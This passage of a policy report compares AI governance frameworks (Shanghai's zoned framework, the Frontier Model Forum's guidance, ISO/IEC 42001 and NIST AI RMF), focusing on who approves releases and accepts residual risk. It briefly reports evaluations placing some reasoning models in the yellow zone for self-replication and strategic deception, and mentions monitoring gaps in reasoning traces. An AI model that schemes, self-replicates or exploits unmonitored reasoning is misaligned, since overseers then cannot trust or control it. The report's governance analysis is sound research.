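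The argument for this scale is that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This is somewhat convincing for a model well behind the frontier. It is weaker for a model at parity, because the closed model it matches has monitoring and account bans that the open one lacks. Tse and colleagues make this point when they argue for lower thresholds, so it is odd that parity exempts a release from third-party audit. A developer could also publish a more dangerous model than last year's and face a lighter review because its competitors had moved further ahead.

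The companion calls for developers to publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights, but it does not mention a company's own directors. For models that reason at length before answering, developers should also disclose whether that reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains unmonitored. Outsiders can verify part of this by running the model themselves, which they cannot do with a closed model.

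Tse and colleagues also want estimates of residual risk to include their uncertainty. The uncertainty is greater for open-weight models because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. A committee that saw only a single figure might approve a release it would otherwise have questioned.

### After release

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but the companion offers no equivalent for published weights. If new evidence moves an open-weight model into the red zone after release, the companion calls for "ecosystem-level responses". In practice, that means action by the platforms that host models, the companies that adapt them, and anyone else who can still limit access. Tse and colleagues want each of these groups to have its own governance, and they consider hosting platforms the natural place for identity checks and monitoring of use. They acknowledge that use restrictions often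 disappear when someone uploads a modified copy, and that responsibility for harm caused by modified models is unsettled.

The framework has a clearer rule for when test results are out of date. Developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training data, architecture, tools or agent abilities, or to how they release it. A company that tested a model for use through its own interface and then decided to publish the weights would have to test again. An auditor could check this by comparing the dates of the tests with the date of the change.

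Chinese developers also have official guidance for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from TC260, a national standards committee, that set four levels of severity for generative AI incidents and divide the handling of them into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. They argue that safety policies with thresholds belong in the first two phases, when a developer decides what it will do and then watches for warning signs. On that view, a yellow line is an early warning, and someone must be assigned to monitor for it.

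Under rules issued in 2023, providers of generative AI that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their models and pass a state security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules mainly concern content and security, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values", rather than catastrophic risk. A regulator can therefore delay a launch without considering whether the model belongs in the red zone.

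### The zones in use

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied version 1.0 in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in the same month as the framework. The report covered 18 models, none of which crossed a red line. The results differed considerably between areas.

| Risk area | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
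| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, several reasoning models in the yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, several reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |

The persuasion result is a problem for the scheme because the yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, and by 2025 the general public was already using persuasive chatbots. If most models are yellow in at least one area, then either most developers will need special authorisation for ordinary products or the label will soon have no effect. A narrower yellow line for persuasion might fix this, for instance one based on influence over many people at once instead of success in a single conversation.

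The researchers who assigned these zones were laboratory staff, with contributors from Concordia AI, and they could not act on them because most of the models belonged to other companies. The report therefore shows that a team can sort models into zones, but not how a developer would behave if its own committee put its model in the yellow zone a week before launch.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026. The project page describes this version, 1.5, as an incremental update with more recent models and benchmarks, and its title page names only Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, who runs the laboratory, is an author of both reports, so they do not provide independent challenge for the laboratory's own models.

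The 2025 results are also old for this field. In August 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" on its Frontier AI Risk Monitor and that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold. The monitor is separate from the framework, so crossing its threshold does not mean that those models entered the framework's yellow or red zone.

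Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how Chinese developers handle release and review. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, citing its potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as staged release in practice. They rely on Z.AI's own statement, and Z.AI co-wrote the companion. The account does not identify who at the company could have withheld the weights.

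In the other case, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the terms. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Most internal risk committees have less protection from the people they assess.

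The evaluation does not show that DeepSeek follows the framework. Under the terms, Concordia AI controls its own findings but not the model's release. The findings may also have come too late to influence DeepSeek's release decision. If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, Concordia AI published its assessment more than three months after that date, when DeepSeek had probably already made that decision.

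## The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance consists of a short issue brief from November 2024 and a series of technical reports that began in April 2025, rather than a single document like the SaferAI and Shanghai frameworks. It is mostly about how the Forum's members write and carry out their own safety policies, which the Forum calls "frontier AI frameworks" or "safety frameworks". In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

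### The 2024 brief

The brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out what the Forum calls a preliminary consensus among its members on what a safety policy should contain. It draws on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Risk governance is the last of its five components.

The Forum hedges nearly every request it makes under that heading. Policies "may" list the company's commitments on internal compliance, if feasible and if other governance documents do not already cover them. They "should" specify the internal and external oversight mechanisms, "as appropriate". They should also describe how the company updates the policy, including any special approvals a change requires, and any help outsiders gave in developing it.

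A company could meet these requests by describing almost any arrangement. For example, it could specify its internal oversight mechanism by writing that its head of product and its chief executive review compliance at a weekly meeting. SaferAI's framework would at least require a chief risk officer who owns no risks, and some oversight by the board.

The brief is firmer about stopping. If a model crosses a threshold and the company has no effective safeguards for it, the company commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. The summary table uses stronger wording, calling this a commitment to pause. According to the Forum, every safety policy that existed at the time had such a commitment. Policies "may" also give the criteria for resuming, but this is optional.

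One of the Seoul commitments has companies explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the policy and the company's adherence to it. The brief's sentence on outsiders is narrower and covers only their part in developing the policy. The brief's "external oversight mechanisms" could still include outside checks on adherence, but each company decides which mechanisms are appropriate.

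### What the Forum has published since

In the brief, the Forum promised later briefs on governance and transparency, which might describe how companies ensure that staff follow a safety policy and how third parties could check. By September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed thirteen newer issue briefs and five technical reports, none with corporate governance in its title. The closest was a May 2026 brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page still mentions governance as a possible subject for publications, but its newest item is from June 2025, so the page may be out of date.

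The technical reports have the same gap. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the series, it defined risk governance as the organisational structures and processes that ensure companies implement, maintain and improve their policies, including third-party assessments. Third-party assessment is the only part of that definition with its own report. The other three reports in the original plan cover capability assessments, thresholds and mitigations, and a fifth, from February 2026, applies the series to cyber risk. In its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum calls the series "the most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on its subject. SaferAI's paper covers governance in far more detail, though the Forum's description may be fair for testing models.

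The statements on governance are therefore scattered, and many of them describe what members do or might do. The table separates these from recommendations.

| Subject | What the Forum wrote | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance | Policies may list the company's commitments | Components brief | Optional |
| Oversight | Policies should specify internal and external mechanisms, as appropriate | Components brief | Recommendation, qualified |
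| Changes to the policy | Policies should specify a process, which may include special approvals | Components brief | Recommendation, qualified |
| Roles | Appropriate separation of duties between assessment and development teams | *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) | Consideration, in a survey of practice |
| Accountability | Clear accountability for decisions based on test results | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Consideration, in a survey of practice |
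| Testing of safeguards | Internal safety teams, external red teams and bug bounties are among the possible approaches | *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) | List of options |
| Internal review | Open-ended tests can involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent | Third-party assessments report (2025) | Description |
| Outside assessment | It can complement internal processes and corporate governance but does not replace them | Third-party assessments report | Description, with a limit |
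| Outside testing of cyber safeguards | Third parties may take part in some cases | Cyber risk report (2026) | Description |

The components brief and the reports on thresholds, third-party assessments and cyber risk do not mention a board of directors, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function.

Separation of duties is the closest of these to the second line. The Forum justifies it on grounds of objectivity, since developers would otherwise be evaluating their own model. But if the testers and the training team both report to a head of research who wants the release, a bad result goes no further unless that person passes it on.

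### What outside assessors may do

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes three functions for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them, strengthen the evidence by testing the model with their own methods, and supplement the developer's staff where it lacks expertise, such as in biosecurity. A developer that used outsiders only as extra staff could truthfully report third-party involvement even if no outsider had checked its conclusions.

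The kind of confirmation most relevant to governance is what the Forum calls a holistic review, in which reviewers follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the claim that the model is safe to release. They look for unstated assumptions, incomplete arguments and weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Such a review could find that the argument for release was poor, but it would not ordinarily reveal that the chief executive had approved the release before reading it. The Forum also notes that these reviews rely on documents, which show how safeguards were meant to work but may not show how they work in practice.

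According to the Forum, developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply they look, with the aim of producing useful test results. The assessors' findings inform the developer's decision but cannot block it. The report excludes "broader AI auditing practices", which would include a review of decision rights. The Forum says it describes current and emerging practice and does not prescribe standards, because none exist yet. SaferAI asks for more, including outside audits of security safeguards.

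In its cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that internal testing benefits from knowledge of the model but may have blind spots because of organisational biases. It therefore wants outsiders involved in testing. It does not extend this remedy to release decisions, although a release committee drawn from the same organisation could have the same blind spots.

### Two thresholds and an unnamed judge

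In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum explains how its members' policies turn test results into decisions. These policies typically use two thresholds, one after the other. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario involving biological weapons. Crossing this threshold can trigger closer assessment and stronger safeguards, but it doesn't stop a release.

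The other threshold concerns residual risk. Once safeguards are in place, the developer asks whether the model is safe enough to release or train further, and should pause or otherwise restrict the work if it is not. SaferAI's pairing of risk and control indicators has the same structure, but SaferAI wants the developer to derive both from a stated risk tolerance. The Forum only surveys the criteria its members use, which are mostly qualitative. For example, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

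Someone has to decide how to apply words like these. Suppose a model crosses the biology threshold and its new safeguards stop 97% of testers' attempts to get dangerous help. The safety team thinks 97% is too low because an attacker can try a hundred times, while the product team thinks it is sufficient because few attackers would persist. Both teams are applying OpenAI's or Amazon's wording correctly. The Forum writes that such judgements combine test results, the expected effectiveness of safeguards and society's resilience, but it does not say who makes them. In the body of the report, it adds that developers "may" add further risk governance procedures once a model crosses the first threshold.

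The Forum agrees with SaferAI that companies should not set the acceptable level of risk alone. It calls for public discussion, input from a range of stakeholders and "appropriate governance structures". But it has no equivalent of SaferAI's interim rule that developers write down and justify their own risk tolerance.

### A fixed or a moving baseline

Both thresholds depend on what the developer compares its model with. Under a fixed baseline, the developer always measures the added risk against the tools that existed at a set date, such as 2023. Under a moving baseline, it measures the added risk against whatever is available now, including competitors' models. The Forum calls this marginal risk assessment and leaves the choice between the two open.

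An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools available in 2023, and that a developer will not release a model that raises this rate by more than five percentage points. Various companies then release four models, one after another.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Rise over 2023 tools | Rise over the previous model |
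|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| B | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| C | 17% | 12 points | 4 points |
| D | 21% | 16 points | 4 points |

The rule allows only model A with the fixed baseline, but all four models with the moving baseline, under which novices end up succeeding about four times as often as in 2023. The Forum calls this "risk creep", and warns that an irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

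A fixed baseline also has problems. A developer that refuses to release model C may lose customers to the maker of model B while attackers use B instead. The Forum thinks developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules, and that such a standard ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

The choice of baseline also affects who can stop a release. Suppose the chief risk officer at the company that built model C objects to releasing it. With a fixed baseline, she needs the company's own test result of 17% and the 2023 figure, and an executive who favors release can dispute only the test. With a moving baseline, the executive can reply that model B is already on the market. She then has to find out how well B performs, how strong its safeguards are and whether attackers can really use it, perhaps within days and without access to the rival's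 data. If she cannot show that C adds much, the release goes ahead. Whoever decides what counts as "already available" therefore influences whether a model is released, and the Forum's report does not assign that job to anyone.

The members' policies, as the Forum summarised them in June 2025, mostly favour the moving baseline. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon measure what a model adds to existing tools. Google's policy makes adopting some protocols depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, used a fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment of a model, before safeguards. It could reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case it committed to staying more conservative than the competitor and to pressing for regulation.

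OpenAI's clause has the most useful conditions. After another company released a comparable model without similar protection, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledged the change, and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to relax the safeguards, so in the example the executive would have to produce the evidence about model B. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the change. As the Forum reports it, the clause doesn't specify who does the confirming.

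The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers match the strictness of the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to match it too. The risk officer would then no longer have to guess about model B. But the standard would still fall if most companies relaxed their safeguards. The Forum has since built a moving baseline into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. As Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a score of zero in 2026 may not mean the same thing as a score of zero in 2028.

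### Why the Forum says so little about governance

One explanation is that members want to keep control of their own governance structures. The Forum depends on their funding, and the brief records what all of them could accept. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent feasible" are what one would expect from companies that agree on testing but not on who should be able to overrule a chief executive. The evidence is circumstantial, since none of these documents shows that a member objected to a stronger text.

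The other explanation is that the Forum leaves general corporate governance to the rules that already cover it. The brief excludes matters "covered by other governance materials", and the thresholds report presents safety policies as an addition to companies' wider risk management. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are listed in the US and so must already have audit committees, which means advice to set one up would add nothing for them.

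This explains the lack of guidance on audit committees better than the lack of guidance on release decisions. In the thresholds report, the Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for extreme AI risks and that these risks warrant "unique governance measures". Stock exchange rules do not specify who decides whether a competitor's model has changed the baseline or whether safeguards are sufficient. The Forum also promised briefs on governance in 2024, so it saw the subject as part of its own work.

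Neither reason fully explains why the Forum has not published even a descriptive report. It could compare who approves a release at each of the six companies, as it compared their baselines. It could do this using policies the companies have already published, and none of them would have to change anything. A company with a weak arrangement might dislike the comparison. The Forum may also have given priority to biology, cyberattacks and AI agents, which account for most of its newer publications.

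## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Frontier Model Forum leaves much of corporate governance to rules that companies already follow. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious source of such rules because, according to the certification company DQS, it was the first certifiable management system standard for AI. Its provisions are general because they have to suit a hospital with a diagnostic tool as well as a frontier developer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text and clause numbers unchanged.

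### How a company gets certified

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the core requirements, which use the word "shall". Any organisation seeking certification has to implement these clauses, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, such as a process for checking training data. A company first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs, then compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary ones. It can also add its own controls. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a company can justify excluding a control by stating that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

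A company may leave out some of the controls, even though they also use "shall". Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, and a company can depart from that guidance without recording a reason.

An outside certifier then audits the company. DQS describes a two-stage audit, after which the certifier issues a certificate and maintains it through periodic surveillance. IEC (2025) classifies this as a third-party activity, unlike a company's audit of itself.

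In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the length of audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented the new rules as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in keeping those providers out. ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for about nineteen months when ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so any certificates from that period predate the AI-specific rules.

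A certificate covers only the management system, which may not span the whole company. Under clause 4.3, the company sets the system's boundaries after considering its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties. A developer might include its chatbot business but leave out the team training its next model, so anyone relying on a certificate should check its scope.

### Top management and the board

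The standard assigns most leadership duties to "top management", the person or group that directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. At a frontier developer, that would normally be the chief executive and other senior executives. But if the management system covers only part of an organisation, top management means whoever runs that part. A technology group that certified only its AI division could therefore treat the head of the division as top management, and nobody above that person would have duties under the standard.

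Clause 5.1 makes top management responsible for establishing an AI policy and objectives, providing resources and building the standard's requirements into the business. A note adds that encouraging a responsible culture can demonstrate leadership, but notes in ISO standards don't impose duties. Under clause 5.2, the AI policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It doesn't have to include a risk tolerance or conditions for stopping development, though Annex B recommends basing the policy partly on how much risk the company is willing to take.

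Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, but it specifies only two responsibilities. Someone must ensure that the management system conforms to the standard, and someone must report on the system's performance to top management. Under this clause, one person could do both while also running the product team.

The clause doesn't require a named owner for each risk or anyone to challenge the owner's decisions. Clause 6.2 comes closer to requiring owners, because a company must decide who is responsible when it plans how to meet an AI objective. If one objective is to prevent theft of its models, the company must make someone responsible for that. But the company chooses its own objectives, so they might not cover a severe risk.

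ISO/IEC 42001 assigns no task to the board of directors. It defines a "governing body" as the people accountable for the organisation's performance and conformance, and gives a board of directors as an example. Apart from this definition, the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions the governing body only in Annex B, in a remark that the governing body's policies should inform the AI policy. The same remark refers to ISO/IEC 38507, a separate guide for members of governing bodies.

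ISO/IEC 42001 therefore doesn't require a certified company's directors to approve the AI policy, receive audit findings or hear about a release, so a certifier can't insist on any of these under the standard. Some directors will do these things anyway, because of company law or the company's own rules.

### Risk assessment and residual risk

Clause 6.1 requires a company to set risk criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The company then identifies its risks, estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood, and compares the results with the criteria. It must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, which is a strength for frontier AI.

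The company also needs a separate process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but can decide whether to show it to outsiders.

Foreseeable misuse would include someone using a model to help make a pathogen. But most of Annex B's examples of societal harm are of other kinds, such as greenhouse gas emissions, election misinformation and accidents with self-driving cars. National security appears in one list, without detail. Assessors who worked only from these examples could miss the risks that the three frameworks address.

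After the assessment, the company chooses its controls and writes a risk treatment plan. "Designated management" must approve the plan and accept the residual risks. This is the standard's main decision right over risk, and the company decides who holds it. The standard does not define "designated management" or require the approver to be independent of the product.

Suppose the developer in the SaferAI example follows ISO/IEC 42001 instead. Its security is one level too low, and its residual risk is 3% a year, above its own limit of 1%. The company plans to reach the higher security level by June. Its head of product, whom it has designated to make such decisions, approves the plan and accepts the 3% risk until then. The company releases the model on schedule, whereas SaferAI's rule would have put development on hold.

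No clause forbids a company from accepting a risk it has classified as unacceptable, and Annex B recommends that the AI policy include processes for handling exceptions. A strict auditor might reasonably object that this goes against the purpose of risk criteria. The company must keep records of its risk assessments and treatments, so an auditor should at least be able to find out that somebody accepted a risk three times the company's own limit.

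If a treatment doesn't work, clause 8.3 requires the company to review it and update the plan. The company has no duty to pause training or withdraw the model in the meantime.

The timing rules are also loose. Companies must repeat risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur", and the wording for impact assessments is similar. The standard doesn't define a significant change. A new frontier model looks like one, and most auditors would probably expect a fresh assessment, but a company could use the "or" to argue that its annual assessment is enough.

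### Internal audit and management review

Under clause 9.2, a company must conduct internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has implemented it effectively.

The company's own requirements could matter most for a frontier developer. If a developer made its safety policy part of its management system, and that policy required the chief risk officer to approve every release, internal auditors would have to check whether she did. Without such a rule, they would not have to check for her approval.

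The standard defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process". The company must choose its auditors and run its audits in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. The auditors can be employees or outsiders working on the company's behalf. No clause requires a permanent audit department or prevents auditors from reporting to the chief executive.

A company could have an engineer from another team audit the release process. She wouldn't be checking her own work, which is probably enough for an ordinary audit, such as one of training records. But her next promotion might depend on the executive who approved the release. Under the standard's wording, the company and its certifier decide whether she is impartial.

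Under ISO/IEC 42001, an internal auditor would have to report her findings to "relevant managers", whereas internal audit in the three lines model reports to the board. Those managers may be the only people who receive the full report, although top management must later consider the audit results in its review.

Clause 9.3 governs that review. Top management must examine the management system at planned intervals, which the company sets. The required information includes:

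- the status of actions from earlier reviews
- relevant changes inside and outside the company, including in what interested parties need and expect
- trends in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), monitoring results and audit results
- opportunities for improvement.

This list does not include the residual risks that designated management has accepted. They might come up under monitoring results, but a chief executive could complete the review without learning that the head of product had accepted a 3% risk. The review must lead to decisions about improving or changing the management system. It is not where a company decides whether to release a particular model, and it can take place long after the release.

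### Annex A controls that affect governance

Six of the 38 controls concern who makes decisions, who can object and who hears about problems. The last column of the table is guidance only.

| Control | What a company does if it selects the control | What Annex B suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | Allocates AI roles according to its needs | Roles for areas such as risk management, safety, security and human oversight |
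| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Sets up a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system | Confidential or anonymous reports, protection from reprisals, qualified staff with powers to investigate |
| A.6.1.3 Design and development processes | Defines and documents the processes | Considering release criteria and the approvals needed at various stages |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Writes a deployment plan and ensures that it meets appropriate requirements first | Requirements such as passed tests and management sign-off |
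| A.8.3 External reporting | Gives interested parties a way to report harm | Channels for users and other outsiders |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Plans how to tell users about incidents | Checking legal duties, including whether to notify authorities |

The guidance on reporting concerns is the most detailed. It covers employees and contractors, and protects both the people who make a report and those who investigate it. Annex B also recommends qualified staff to receive reports, a point that SaferAI's framework leaves open. The recommended escalation route leads to management, so a complaint about the chief executive could still reach the chief executive's own team.

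A company could also select control A.3.3 but leave out anonymity without explaining why, because it doesn't have to justify departures from the guidance. If it left out the whole control, it would have to justify doing so, and a certifier could question the justification.

The controls on development and deployment come closest to governing a release. The guidance on development mentions approvals "at various stages", which could include approval to start training. For deployment, Annex B suggests that release criteria can include management approvals, which the head of product alone could give. Neither control gives anyone a veto or requires a separate opinion from somebody outside the product team.

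### Changes since 2023

ISO and IEC do not appear to have amended the standard. CEN, a European standards body, approved the text of ISO/IEC (2023) as a European standard without modification on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption doesn't by itself make compliance compulsory.

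The changes so far have come through companion standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from the committee responsible for AI standards, lists two new ones related to governance, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42006 on rules for certifiers. The committee was also working on AI incident reporting, risks from generative AI and a general framework for certification schemes. One of its working groups planned to consider within three years whether its existing standards needed revision.

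Guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 is also being developed. *ISO/IEC AWI 42003*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the project was registered in March 2025 and will cover the competencies of people who work on AI management systems. The guidance could clarify who should count as "designated management", but it would not normally add certification requirements.

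### The Oxford comparison of safety policies with standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work. Three of the paper's authors, including Simeon Campos, were at SaferAI, so similarities between its recommendations and SaferAI's are unsurprising.

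They worked mainly with ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies them to AI. They left ISO/IEC 42001 aside because risk management is only one part of a management system. Their findings on governance are still relevant to ISO/IEC 42001 because it refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, both standards hold top management accountable for managing risk and separate oversight bodies accountable for overseeing that work. The companies' policies usually assign risk management to a particular person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with higher management involved in decisions. Only some of the policies hint at an oversight function, such as the role OpenAI gives to its board's Safety and Security Committee.

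Ziosi and colleagues attribute some of the variation to corporate structure. Frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products. The researchers found little guidance on how to allocate responsibility in these settings. The policies also mostly were vague about resources or did not mention them, although standards treat resources as a basic condition for risk management. By contrast, clauses 5.1 and 7.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 require a company to provide the resources that its AI management system needs.

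In other respects the companies went further than the standards. Some policies provide for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly address. Several also involve outside experts or testers, while Ziosi and colleagues found that risk management standards rarely include third-party testing. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests consulting experts on impacts where necessary, and certifiers examine the management system, but a company can be certified without letting any outsider test its models.

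The memo recommends that future standards for frontier AI clearly separate management from oversight, protect channels for reporting non-compliance, and define what triggers the involvement of outside experts. ISO/IEC 42001 already has an optional control for reporting concerns. It does not require companies to separate management from oversight, which is covered by guidance in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, so a certifier cannot refuse a company an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for lacking that separation.

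## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

No certifier checks whether a company follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), so a company faces no formal consequences for ignoring part of it. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after public comment on a concept paper and two drafts.

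The main part, which NIST calls the Core, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and is meant to apply throughout the other three. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing it, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks. The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as a result the organisation has achieved, which NIST calls an outcome. For example, under Govern 1.6, "mechanisms are in place" to keep an inventory of AI systems.

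NIST writes in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may select only some of the subcategories. A company could therefore leave out any single outcome and still honestly claim to use the AI RMF. It is more useful to ask what a company would have to do to truthfully claim a particular outcome.

Campos and colleagues credit NIST for treating governance as a separate component, and they match their other three components to NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions. They didn't take their governance roles from NIST, since its Core includes neither a chief risk officer nor an audit committee.

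### Responsibility and risk tolerance

Under Govern 2.1, an organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and "lines of communication" for managing AI risk and makes them clear to its staff. A developer could do this with a chart that makes "the safety team" responsible for biological risk without naming a risk owner. The chart's lines of communication could also run only from the safety team to the head of product.

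Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI systems. Executives can do this by deciding on each release themselves, or by letting the head of product decide while remaining accountable for the result.

The first draft was also vague, saying that executives were to consider such decisions "ultimately to be their responsibility". BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to clarify that the executive team should have a role in approving governance policies and in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems. The final wording is a little firmer than the draft but gives executives neither role.

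Three outcomes deal with risk tolerance. Under Govern 1.3, the organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management a system needs, based on the organisation's tolerance. Under Map 1.5, it determines and documents that tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, it demonstrates that a system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" before deploying it.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) doesn't set a risk tolerance, but advises organisations to follow any guidelines their sector already has and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance. It defines tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a bank deciding how much of its own money to risk on property loans, but it suits a frontier developer less well, because if a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims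 will have had no part in the developer's objectives. Under this definition, a developer can set its tolerance without consulting anyone outside the company. Campos and colleagues instead define tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept.

NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings while the difficulties of specifying risk tolerances remain unresolved. Frontier models are a plausible example, though NIST doesn't name them, because estimates of catastrophic risk are still so uncertain.

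Measure 2.6 is nevertheless stricter on this point than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Under the ISO standard, the head of product in the earlier example could accept a risk of 3% a year, even though the company's own limit is 1%, and release the model on schedule. A company that did this could not truthfully claim to have achieved Measure 2.6.

The company could, however, raise its limit to 3%. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and none of the three outcomes restricts who may change them or when. If the company raised its limit a week before launch, it would still have a documented tolerance, and its model would fall within that limit.

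### Assessors and the decision to proceed

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" means a company can use only its own staff, such as an engineer from a neighbouring team who reports to the same head of research as the system's developers. This rules out people marking their own work, but it does not provide independent challenge if that head of research also decides on the release. Measure 1.3 also gives assessors no say over the release.

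The assessors may consult outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high risk tolerance could therefore justify consulting few of them, although it may need outside opinion most.

In Manage 1.1, which covers the release decision, "a determination is made as to whether" the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. NIST does not specify who decides, so it could be a committee, the chief executive or the head of product. Because the outcome applies to development as well as deployment, a company that achieves it also has to decide whether to continue training a model. NIST also describes an earlier go/no-go decision, at the end of Map, and does not assign that one either.

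NIST puts its rule for stopping in the introductory part of the AI RMF, outside the Core. It writes that when a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". One of its examples of unacceptable risk is that "catastrophic risks are present". The rule resembles SaferAI's stopping rule and covers training as well as release.

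SaferAI's hold begins when a measurement of the safeguards misses a target the company set in advance, while NIST's begins when somebody concludes that the risk is unacceptable. NIST doesn't specify whose conclusion counts, so its rule doesn't settle what happens if the chief risk officer thinks a model's biological abilities are a catastrophic risk and the chief executive thinks they are manageable. A company that worked only through the 72 subcategories might not come across the rule at all.

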